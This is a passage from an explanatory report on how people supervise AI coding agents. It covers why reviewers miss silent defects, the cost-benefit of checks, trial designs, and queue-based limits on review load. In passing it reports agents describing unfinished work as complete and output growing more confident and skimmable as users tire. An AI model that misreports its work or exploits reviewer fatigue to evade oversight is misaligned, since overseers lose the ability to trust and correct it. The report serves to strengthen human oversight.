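The first two rows account for 29 of the 43 failures. Stress could explain these, because a reviewer under pressure might stop after a quick check, but a relaxed reviewer who didn't know what to test would leave the same record. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a developer who has used agents for a year isn't necessarily better at checking their work.

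#### Tiredness, workload and heart rate

Participants fixed 51.4% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first, which suggests that tiredness was not the main cause of missed defects. They checked about as often in both rounds but were better at recognising the defects in the second. The researchers had shown them their first-round results during the break, and several participants said this made them more suspicious. One thought there "might be a trap in the questions".

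The improvement counts against the simple account that people miss more as they tire. Tiredness may still have had an effect that feedback and practice outweighed. Results from six short tasks are also weak evidence of how well people review in the fifth hour of a working day or at the end of a bad month.

Participants wore a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of these differed reliably between caught and missed defects, and physical arousal declined over the session as people settled in. Averages over a whole task could hide a brief moment of stress, so the result is only weak evidence that stress made no difference. It is stronger evidence against using wearables to identify who is reviewing badly.

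The study could have offered a more direct test, since participants completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every task, but the paper reports no scores. Those scores would show whether the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other reported a higher workload on the task where they missed it. Even so, a high score could result from good scrutiny, because participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect.

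#### After a visible failure

Participants also seemed to check more carefully just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A single correct task is unlikely to exhaust anyone, so a decline this quick would point to renewed trust in the agent, much like the complacency in the flight-simulator experiments.

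The evidence for such a quick decline is weak. The 9.1% represents one catch in 11 tasks done by six people, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. It is also suspiciously low. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if the failure had merely stopped helping, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it only suggestive. Scheduling visible failures to keep reviewers alert would be premature.

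### Shortcuts and the reasons for them

Developers describe checking agents' code in ways that would let such silent defects through. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in their interviews with experienced developers:

- They read the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim summaries, file lists or function names for anything odd.
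- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject well enough to judge.

Reviewers who relied on tests would have missed every silent defect in the programming experiment. The last shortcut is perhaps the most worrying, because reviewers check less carefully where they are least able to notice a problem. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

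People can take any of these shortcuts without being stressed. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can fully inspect. People also decide how much to check based on what is at stake. One interviewee let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Dissanayake and colleagues held 12 interviews before their experiment. One person knew he was skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem", while others said they noticed they were skipping them only after something had gone wrong.

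Familiarity seems to be a common reason people check permission requests less carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third (34%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and, the interviewee said, "after that, I stopped caring". Nearly a third (32%) of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

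Deadlines were another reason for not reading code. A developer with three hours to deliver described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. In the same survey, 42% sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. Of the survey's results, this comes closest to showing that strain reduces scrutiny, but the question combined the three reasons in one answer, and someone who is short of time may not be tired. People who skip the explanation may also still check other things, such as the command.

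Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less review.

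Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Approval logs therefore leave out some of the people who found permission requests most annoying, and a company that studied only those logs would underestimate how much the requests bother users.

### Strain from checking

Of the three links in the chain, the first (that review work is a strain) has the most support, but using an agent does not make work harder overall for most people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of the 203 developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Both can be true because an agent may save a developer four hours of routine typing and leave her with one hour of difficult reading.

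Developers most often gave these high ratings to understanding code the agent had written (59%), tracking changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was correct and finished (57%). These demands went with lower satisfaction and greater self-doubt, which suggests that many developers did not enjoy them, though some people like hard problems. The self-reports in the BCG survey by Bedard and colleagues suggest the same.

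Two experiments with AI tools for programmers produced different results on workload. Guangrui Fan, Dandan Liu and colleagues gave 60 people three Python tasks, with and without an AI coding assistant, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's online review of the conference paper. The assistant lowered workload, saved time and improved the code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the amount of checking statistically explained part of the rise. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants had to understand existing code, and AI help increased their workload regardless of the code's size or their experience.

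The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. An assistant that writes code does part of the programmer's job, so the programmer can end up with less work even after checking the code. When an assistant explains code, the programmer still has to understand the code and must also compare the explanation with it. If this is right, AI help should be most tiring where the reviewer has to understand everything anyway. A summary of each customer's claim might burden Marta more than it helps her if she has to check it against the file.

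Neither experiment involved an agent working through a long task by itself. In the first, Fan and colleagues measured checking by combining failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. A tired programmer pauses more and makes more mistakes, so this measure may partly reflect the fatigue it was supposed to explain.

Checking also takes up a larger share of the job when writing code takes less time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that the balance of their work had shifted from creating code to verifying it, though the amount of review had not increased. A developer might therefore feel worn down by checking because she has lost the coding that gave her a rest from it. If so, giving her some code to write would help her more than shortening her review queue.

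### Strain and careless approval

Evidence for the second link (that strain reduces scrutiny) is much weaker. The most relevant figures come from the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found monitoring agents during other tasks more demanding tended to agree more (rank correlation ρ = 0.236), as did those who found handling approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (ρ = 0.224).

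These associations are small. Each demand accounts for about 5% of the variation in developers' ranking on the question about approval (the square of the correlation). If the answers followed bell curves, about 58 of every 100 developers who found monitoring more demanding than average would also be above average in approving code they did not understand, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The estimates are also uncertain. The researchers tested 198 pairs of answers in this part of the survey, and both results were barely statistically significant after correction for that number of tests.

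Still, both demands involve divided attention, which also made people miss malfunctions in the flight simulator. The other eight demands were not reliably associated with developers approving code they did not understand. These eight included reviewing code written by others, the activity people most often found very demanding. If this pattern holds up, managers would do better to target interruptions and competing work than the difficulty of the code.

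Wu and colleagues leave the direction of causation open, but propose as a hypothesis for later studies that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't understand. The reverse is also plausible, because a developer who approved last week's code without understanding it will find this week's changes harder to follow. A tight deadline could also cause both. The question about approval includes a lack of time in its wording, so people who were short of time had good reason to agree with it whether or not they felt strained.

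Interviews suggest that strain can also go with closer scrutiny, because worry leads some people to check carefully and the checking exhausts them. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about reading each of the agent's requests and deciding on it by hand, and added, "This really is exhausting." In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners who worried about being held accountable for an AI's output responded by checking more. One went through results line by line and felt she had to work harder with AI than without it.

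A team could include some reviewers who approve carelessly because they are overwhelmed and others who are worn out because they read everything before approving it. A survey of the team might then find no association between strain and catch rates, even though strain made several reviewers careless. A manager should check catch rates before moving work from the most tired reviewers to the most relaxed ones, because this might also move it from careful people to careless ones.

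### Which links the studies tested

None of these studies reports strain, scrutiny and missed faults for the same people. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest by collecting workload ratings, detailed records of checking and a count of missed defects. The table shows the main studies' evidence on each link.

| Study | Review work and strain | Strain and scrutiny | Scrutiny and missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
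| Anthropic | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: counted missed commands, but did not report how closely testers read |
| Yan | Partly: compared effort ratings between designs and found no reliable difference | Not tested | Partly: counted unwanted actions that people approved |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Collected workload ratings but reported no scores | Not tested directly; heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught from missed defects | Yes: traced each check and whether the participant fixed the defect |
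| Wu and colleagues | Yes, by self-report | Weak associations by self-report, direction unknown | Not tested |
| Salerno and colleagues | Interview accounts only | People's own reasons for checking less | Not tested |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Interview accounts of difficult review, no measure of strain | Described shortcuts, but not whether strain caused them | Not tested |
| *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* | Interview accounts only | Interview accounts of worry leading to closer checking | Not tested |
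| Fan and colleagues, as described by CHI 2026 map | Yes, in an experiment with coding assistants | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* | Yes for workload, in an experiment on understanding code | Not tested | Not tested |

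## Working out whether stress is the cause

Marta catches fewer planted faults in the afternoons. By then she is more tired, but she has also read dozens of similar replies, seen the agent get nearly all of them right, and perhaps fallen behind her daily target. Any of these could make her miss more faults, and they call for different remedies.

### What each cause would look like

The table shows what a team could expect to see if only one cause were at work. These predictions are based on the theories and experiments described above, so a team should treat them as hypotheses.

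| Cause | Strain scores | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Time per item | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress from overload | High, and rising with the load | Falls as strain rises, recovers after rest | Falls if reviewers wave doubtful items through, rises if they get confused | Short if they skim, long if they are exhausted | Fewer items, more rest |
| Boredom | Low interest; effort ratings may still be high | Falls in long, dull stretches, even for obvious faults | Little change | Erratic | More varied work |
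| Habituation | No consistent change | Falls as similar prompts repeat, recovers when they look different | Falls | Shorter with each repeat | Fewer repeated prompts |
| Complacency after good results | Normal or low | Falls after a run of sound items, may recover after a visible failure | Falls | Shorter after a good run | Accurate figures on how often the agent fails |
| Time pressure from targets | High time pressure, fatigue may be normal | Falls when the target tightens, recovers as soon as it is lifted | Usually falls, if approving is quicker than rejecting | Short for nearly all items | A looser target |
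| Lack of expertise | Often high for complexity | Low from the start of the day for certain kinds of fault | Often high | Normal or long | Training, or a reviewer who knows the subject |
| A reasoned choice to check less | Unrelated to checking | Low where faults are cheap or rare, high where they are costly | Low for skipped items | Almost none for skipped items | Drop the check, make it cheaper or reward it |

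Several causes would produce the same weekly averages, with quick approvals, fewer catches and fewer false alarms. Seeing what brings the catch rate back up is more informative. If Marta improves on afternoons when she has no target but is just as tired, time pressure is a better explanation than fatigue. If she improves only after a break, the target probably matters less.

Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain her decline, since she knows as much at four o'clock as at nine. It could still explain many of the 30% of faults she misses in the mornings.

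Time per item can be hard to interpret. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that measures scrutiny by counting clicks and keystrokes could wrongly classify a careful reviewer as idle.

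Causes can also combine. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that rushing made them "more mindless because I just need to get it done". A tight target can make a reviewer skip checks to save time and can also wear her down, so evidence of time pressure does not rule out stress.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

A reviewer may also skip a check because it isn't worth the time. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's outputs are faulty, each fault that gets through costs the company $2,000, and a check catches half of the faults. On average, a check is worth

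0.005 × $2,000 × 0.5 = $5

At $60 an hour, a check that takes a reviewer eight minutes costs $8. If the check is worth $5 on average, it loses $3 on average. A tired reviewer and a rested one may then both skip it, and a break would not change their decision.

Reviewers can also do part of a check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that finds most faults early and then brings diminishing returns:

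chance of finding a fault = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the time spent checking, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If five minutes of checking finds half of the faults, κ is about 7.2 minutes. In the example above, the most profitable check would last about 2.4 minutes. It would catch only 28% of the faults but save $2.79 for $2.36 of time, whereas the five-minute check only breaks even. A short check is therefore not always careless. If fewer than about 0.36% of outputs were faulty, no check of any length would pay.

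The same model predicts that a sensible reviewer will catch a smaller share of faults as the agent improves. In an example by Lijo, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix if caught, and 600 if missed. A reviewer who knew these figures and the fault rate would catch about 92% of faults when 10% of outputs were faulty, 58% when 2% were, and 15% when 1% were. So if the catch rate falls while the agent improves, stress might have nothing to do with it.

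People seem to adjust their checking to the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of practitioners said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky, and 77% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues put less effort into the tasks because they "felt low stakes". However, reviewers may be unable to explain such choices. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) draws on a theory from behavioural economics that people subconsciously weigh the costs and benefits of effort.

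#### When the reviewer has the wrong figures

A reasoned choice can still be bad if the reviewer underestimates how often the agent fails. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked short financial briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the AI reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This result illustrates the model but is not direct evidence about people.

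A reviewer who has stopped checking an agent's outputs may not notice that her estimate of its reliability is out of date. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that people learn an AI's true reliability only by verifying its answers. Accurate estimates also take a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of an agent's outputs are faulty, a team would have to audit about 600 outputs without finding a fault, using an audit that would catch any fault present.

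Complacency and a reasoned choice can therefore look identical. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task that it handled badly. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or the stakes may have been too low to justify careful checking. Lijo suggests that an experiment could separate these explanations by varying the stakes or telling people the AI's true error rate. A team can easily share the error rate. If Marta checks more after learning the agent's error rate, she had probably been underestimating it.

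Even a deliberate decision to skip checks can result from fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without asking. Writing such a rule is a deliberate act, but some users may have done it because they were tired of the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. Software that infers a reviewer's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

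#### When the company wants the check and the reviewer doesn't

A check can be worth $5 to the company and nothing to the reviewer, who does the work but doesn't bear the $2,000 loss. Paying her for correct outputs would be expensive, because in the example a check makes an output only 0.25 percentage points more likely to be correct. If she needs $5 to make the effort of a check worthwhile, the bonus would have to be $2,000 for every correct output, or $20,000 if faults became ten times rarer.

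Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that every payment scheme based only on accuracy has this problem, because the payment needed grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The business researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that companies may even rationally prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

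Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for correcting planted faults. If 3% of items contained a planted fault and a check caught half of them, a bonus of about $333 per catch would cover the $5 of effort per check, however rarely the AI made mistakes of its own. The bonuses would cost an average of $5 an item, the same as the reviewer's time. This mathematical result assumes that workers know all the rates and maximise their own gain. In practice, a bonus for catches alone would also encourage reviewers to reject sound items.

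This is worth doing only if the check is worth what it costs the company. Otherwise, the company should drop the check or find a cheaper one.

### When missed faults cause the stress

Stress can be the result of a missed fault rather than its cause, which is called reverse causation. Suppose Marta approves a reply with the wrong payment on Monday, the customer complains on Wednesday, and her manager asks her to explain. If she fills in a stress questionnaire on Friday, the team will see a stressed reviewer who missed a fault, even though the blame for the fault caused her stress.

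In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers feared being held responsible for code that they only partly understood or no longer regarded as their own. The interviews in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* suggest that this fear leads to strain because the extra checking takes more mental effort than people can comfortably sustain.

Reverse causation could also hide a harmful effect of stress. If blame makes Marta both more anxious and more careful, she may do some of her best checking in her most stressful weeks. Stress and missed faults could then appear unrelated, even if long periods of stress eventually made her careless.

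A poor agent could cause both stress and missed faults. Wu and colleagues found that developers who ran into problems with their agents more often, such as unfinished work that the agent described as complete, tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt. An agent with more problems also gives developers more faults to miss. If the agent is the cause of both, developers would need a better agent, and reducing their stress might not help them catch more faults.

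Planted faults can help rule out reverse causation, in which missing faults causes stress, because a reviewer can't be stressed by a miss they don't know about. This requires measuring the reviewer's stress before they see each planted fault and withholding their results until the measurements are finished. Earlier mistakes that the reviewer knows about could still affect both their stress and their checking.

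### A trial of review load

In a randomised trial, chance decides who has a heavy day, so a reviewer's earlier mistakes cannot explain why her load was high. For example, the software could randomly give half of a group of eight, Marta and seven colleagues, their usual 90 replies each morning and the other half 45. Both halves would get the same mix of claims and work the same hours. Because the high load is the current one, the trial would not add to anyone's work or let more faults reach customers.

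The team plants faults in 3% of replies on both kinds of day and makes sure the faults are equally hard to catch. Reviewers rate their fatigue at the start of the day and at fixed times during the shift. To study the effect of strain, the team compares each rating with the share of later faults the reviewer catches.

Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55% takes about 160 planted faults on light days and about 160 on heavy days. The faults accumulate more slowly on light days, so eight reviewers would need about six weeks. The result would show whether load affects the catch rate, but not whether strain is the reason, because reviewers also have half as much time for each reply on heavy days.

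Randomizing the workload each day can make a heavy load seem less harmful than it is, because a reviewer worn out from a heavy Monday may also do badly on a light Tuesday. Randomizing by week would reduce this problem and allow exhaustion to build up, but the trial would take longer.

### How much of the effect runs through strain

Suppose the trial finds that heavy days raise strain by 0.8 points on the seven-point fatigue scale and lower the catch rate by 15 percentage points. The team then compares days with the same load and finds that each extra point of strain goes with a catch rate 5 points lower. It can now divide up the effect of load:

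Through strain: 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points

By other routes: 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points

Statisticians call this mediation analysis. If the estimate is right, removing the extra strain while leaving Marta with 90 replies would recover only about 4 of the 15 points. Most of the loss would come from something else, such as having less time for each reply.

The calculation assumes that, among days with the same load, nothing else affects both strain and catches. The lottery does not guarantee this, because it randomizes only the load. On some days Marta may get unusually complicated claims, which tire her and also contain faults that are harder to see. Part of the 5-point difference would then come from the claims. If strain itself accounted for only 2 of those 5 points, its share of the 15 points would be 1.6 instead of 4.

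Strain can also seem less harmful than it is if Marta is most tired on the days when she reads most carefully. Comparing her only with herself removes lasting differences between reviewers, such as skill, but not differences between her days. A crude fatigue rating also tends to understate how much of the effect comes through strain.

CHI 2026 map describes Fan and colleagues' finding that checking partly explained the rise in programmers' stress and fatigue. This explanation assumes that nothing else caused both the extra checking and the fatigue. Something else could have, because the researchers controlled which kind of AI help people received but not how much they checked.

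The estimate would also be imprecise. If strain ratings typically varied by about one point among days with the same load, the roughly 490 planted faults from the six-week trial would give the 4-point estimate a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that a heavy load leads reviewers to catch fewer faults, but too small to show much about the role of strain.

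#### Randomising a remedy as well

The team can test the role of strain more directly by also randomising something that lowers it, such as a longer lunch break, while keeping the number of replies and the review time the same. Suppose the break lowers strain by 0.5 points and raises the catch rate by 2.5 points. The catch rate then rises 5 points for each point that strain falls, which agrees with the earlier estimate. If strain fell and the catch rate clearly did not improve, strain would be an unlikely cause.

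Because a lottery decides who gets the break, this test can work even if other factors affect both strain and how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. But it assumes that the break affects how many they catch only by lowering strain, and a break might also relieve boredom or make repeated prompts feel fresh again. Testing a second remedy that lowers strain in a different way would help, because the two remedies are less likely to share side effects.

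The remedy needs to be strong because a small effect is hard to detect. Detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of faults caught would take about 5,800 planted faults with the break and as many without it, far more than one team could manage. If a remedy lowered strain by two points and so raised the share caught by 10 percentage points, about 375 planted faults with the remedy and 375 without it would be enough.

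### A version for a team that cannot run a trial

A team with too little time or too few reviewers for a trial can still rule out some causes. For six to eight weeks, it can record each reviewer's load, fatigue ratings, time per item and results on planted faults. It should also note the type of case, any change of agent version, and the dates of complaints, because these could explain a bad week. It can then compare each reviewer's heavy and light days on similar cases.

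When a reviewer misses a planted fault, the team can give her a similar one on a quiet morning with no target to meet. If she keeps missing that kind of fault, she probably needs training or a better way to check. If she catches it, she has the skill, and the team should look for what was different when she missed the first one.

The team can also change one condition at a time. It might drop the target on some afternoons, vary the appearance of the prompts, or tell reviewers the agent's real fault rate. Tossing a coin to choose the afternoons is simple and keeps the manager from picking ones that would have been easy anyway.

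Logs can provide an early warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who stops asking has probably stopped reviewing. Almost any reason in the table could explain this, so it helps locate a problem but doesn't identify the cause. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. If it does, the user is reviewing different material in the afternoon than in the morning, and the agent may be causing some of the decline.

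If reviewers catch fewer errors but their strain stays flat, stress is probably not the main cause. If strain rises at the same time, the team can't conclude that stress caused the misses or estimate how much of the decline is due to strain, because busy days may also bring harder cases, tighter deadlines and absent colleagues. A manager who finds that reviewers catch more errors with a shorter queue can still keep it, but won't know whether a longer break would have worked as well.

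## Setting each reviewer's load and hours

A team can shorten its review queue without knowing why faults get through. It first has to work out how much review its agents create. Counting the agents is easy but doesn't measure the load well, because two agents can differ widely in how many minutes of reading they require.

### How much review the agents create

This formula gives the share of a reviewer's time that careful review would fill:

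load = agents × items per agent-hour × minutes per careful review ÷ 60

Suppose each agent finishes three changes an hour and a careful review takes five minutes. Reviewing one agent's work then takes 15 minutes of every hour, or 25% of the reviewer's time. Three agents take up 75%, and four take up all of it. With six agents, 18 changes arrive every hour, so the reviewer can spend only 3.3 minutes on each to keep up.

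*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, uses the same limit and adds that fatigue or overload can reduce a reviewer's capacity. If a tired reviewer needs seven minutes for a change that took five in the morning, reviewing the work of three agents would take 105% of the afternoon.

The team should estimate the minutes per review by timing real reviews, including the time spent looking things up and writing comments. It should use the average time rather than the time a typical review takes. If nine changes take three minutes each and the tenth takes 23, the average is five minutes, although a typical review takes three.

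The formula leaves out the time spent repairing faults that review missed. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI drafts, includes this time in the work that AI creates. If one change in twenty comes back and takes half an hour to fix, that adds an average of 1.5 minutes per change. Three agents then fill 98% of a reviewer's time instead of 75%.

### Why a nearly full queue is slow

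A load of 90% sounds efficient, but changes don't arrive evenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at 10:00 can't save those minutes for 10:30, when four changes arrive together. The simplest queue model assumes that items arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. It gives

average minutes from arrival to decision = minutes per review ÷ (1 − load)

| Load | Average time from arrival to decision, with five-minute reviews |
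|---|---|
| 25% | 7 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 75% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| 100% | No stable average: the backlog keeps growing |

Going from 75% to 90% gives the reviewer only a fifth more work but makes each change take two and a half times as long.

Uneven review times cause part of the delay. If every review took exactly five minutes, a change would take 12.5 minutes at a load of 75% instead of 20. Occasional long repairs make times more uneven and lengthen the wait. In an illustrative example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, because each task takes half an hour to review and 15% of tasks later need long repairs. When one task arrives every two hours, tasks wait about 42 minutes for attention with AI and 33 without it, even though AI saves nine minutes of work per task. Waits are shorter with AI only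 when about three or more tasks arrive every four hours.

A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to spend less time on each draft, because every minute spent on one delays all the others. In the model, a sensible reviewer skips any draft whose apparent risk is below a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their example, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. By their formula, the review of a draft with an even chance of containing an error would shrink from about 46 minutes to 13. The reviewer would therefore check less just when more drafts needed checking, even without being tired or upset.

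According to *Flow-by-Flow*, patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that leave them fewer hours for each application, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A promotion changes other things too, so the reduced time may not be the only cause.

The search formula that Lijo uses gives a rough estimate of how many more faults a reviewer would miss if she oversaw more agents. If five minutes of checking finds half of the faults, 3.3 minutes finds about 37%. If 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer with four agents and five minutes per change would catch 12 faults and miss 12 over 100 hours. With six agents, she would have 3.3 minutes per change and would catch 13 faults and miss 23, which would look like a slight improvement to a manager who counted only the catches.

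### What to limit

A limit on load is the best starting point because it reflects both how much the agents produce and how long that output takes to check. Having review fill about 75% of the time left after breaks and meetings is a reasonable target, since delay grows steeply above that level, though no experiment has established the figure for agent review. Three other kinds of limit can supplement the limit on load.

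#### The number of agents

Researchers who study robots and drones have tried to predict how many machines one person can handle. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed a rule that divides the time a robot can work unattended by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adds one. By this rule, if each agent works for 20 minutes and then stops for a five-minute review, one person could handle five agents (20 ÷ 5 + 1).

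That estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the time agents spend waiting for their reviewer. In 2008, Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to a prediction of how many drones one operator can control, and the predicted number fell by up to 67%. The drones waited mainly because operators lost track of the situation and noticed late that a drone needed them. A cut that large would reduce five agents to fewer than two.

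Coding agents also wait unnoticed. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own organisation, Microsoft Research, who often ran several coding sessions at once. Most ran between two and four, and eight usually ran three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra effort. They most often overlooked errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit stuck until its owner happened to look.

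Better displays can raise the number of agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that marks which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, participants completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. They also said that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. A dashboard may therefore let people run more agents without helping them judge the work, and a company that raises its limit because of one should check that reviewers still catch the same share of errors.

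The BCG survey found that self-reported productivity peaked at three AI tools, but this is a poor basis for a limit on a reviewer's load. The survey counted tools, so someone running ten agents in one program uses one tool, while someone with a chatbot, a transcription service and a slide generator uses three. The people with the most tools also differed in other ways. Axios reports that the workers most at risk of brain fry were early adopters, and Julie Bedard said the problem was affecting people whom others saw as high performers.

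The finding justifies asking someone who uses four or more tools whether the switching is worth it, but not capping reviewers at three agents. Three agents also fill 75% of a reviewer's time in the example above, but the match with the finding is a coincidence. If careful review took ten minutes instead of five, three agents would create 90 minutes of review every hour.

#### The amount of reading

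Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed code reviews from a training course for programmers and found that 200 lines an hour or slower was an effective speed, at which reviewers found more than half of the defects. SmartBear, which sells code review software, ran a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reading no more than 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour, in sessions of at most 60 to 90 minutes. Both studies predate AI-written code, in which mistakes may look more plausible.

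These speeds are far below reading speed. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even 20 lines a minute is 1,200 an hour, six times the speed that Kemerer and Paulk found effective. A developer could read a 400-line change in 10 to 20 minutes but would need two hours to review it at 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a five-minute review covers about 17 lines, or 42 at Cisco's upper speed.

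A cap on the size of each change is a useful addition to a limit on a reviewer's load, because the average load can look acceptable even when it includes one huge change. The cap doesn't help when reviewers approve an agent's actions, because a one-line command can delete a database.

#### The catch rate

Of these measures, only the catch rate directly shows whether faults get through. It works better for testing a limit that the team has already set by time and size than for finding one. If reviewers clearly catch more planted faults at a lower load, the limit was too high. A team could also find a limit by raising the load step by step until reviewers start missing more planted faults, but this is slow because comparing two loads can take more than 300 of them. Few teams could use this method to choose between three agents and four.

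### How many hours people spend supervising AI

Most workers spend far less than a full day reviewing AI output. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports a 2026 survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They estimated that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI useful, which Glean calls "botsitting". This included 2.2 hours supervising output and 1.7 hours fixing mistakes, or about four hours of review and correction. Most of the rest went on giving the AI context, such as explaining which file was the latest.

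Correcting AI output seems to be the most tiring part. For each additional 10% of their AI time that workers spent debugging, they were 40% more likely to say that AI wore them out. Glean sells a workplace AI platform, so it benefits if employers see missing context as an expensive problem. Workers also had to estimate from memory how they divided their hours, which few people could do accurately.

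Anthropic's own staff are at the other extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Sessions may vary in length, so this share can't be converted into hours per week. Anthropic separately reports that users of its coding tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure includes every kind of use, not only managing agents.

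The study also estimated how long it would take to read everything that the agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

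An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover about 2% of the output. No engineer could read all of it, even using all 168 hours in the week, so engineers must decide which parts to review. This doesn't mean that Anthropic needs ten times as many reviewers, because much of the output is probably intermediate notes that nobody needs to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates before people can intervene as a failure of concern.

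According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spend 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, however, so the waiting may not justify having people answer faster. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The queue example suggests it shouldn't matter much, since a reviewer needs spare time to always be available to some agents, and one without any keeps every agent waiting.

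Wilmers and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells these agents and benefits from evidence that they produce a lot. Anthropic's staff are also unusually skilled with the tools and feel unusual pressure to use them. Their figures are better evidence of where heavy use leads than of how most offices work today.

### Breaks and shorter spells

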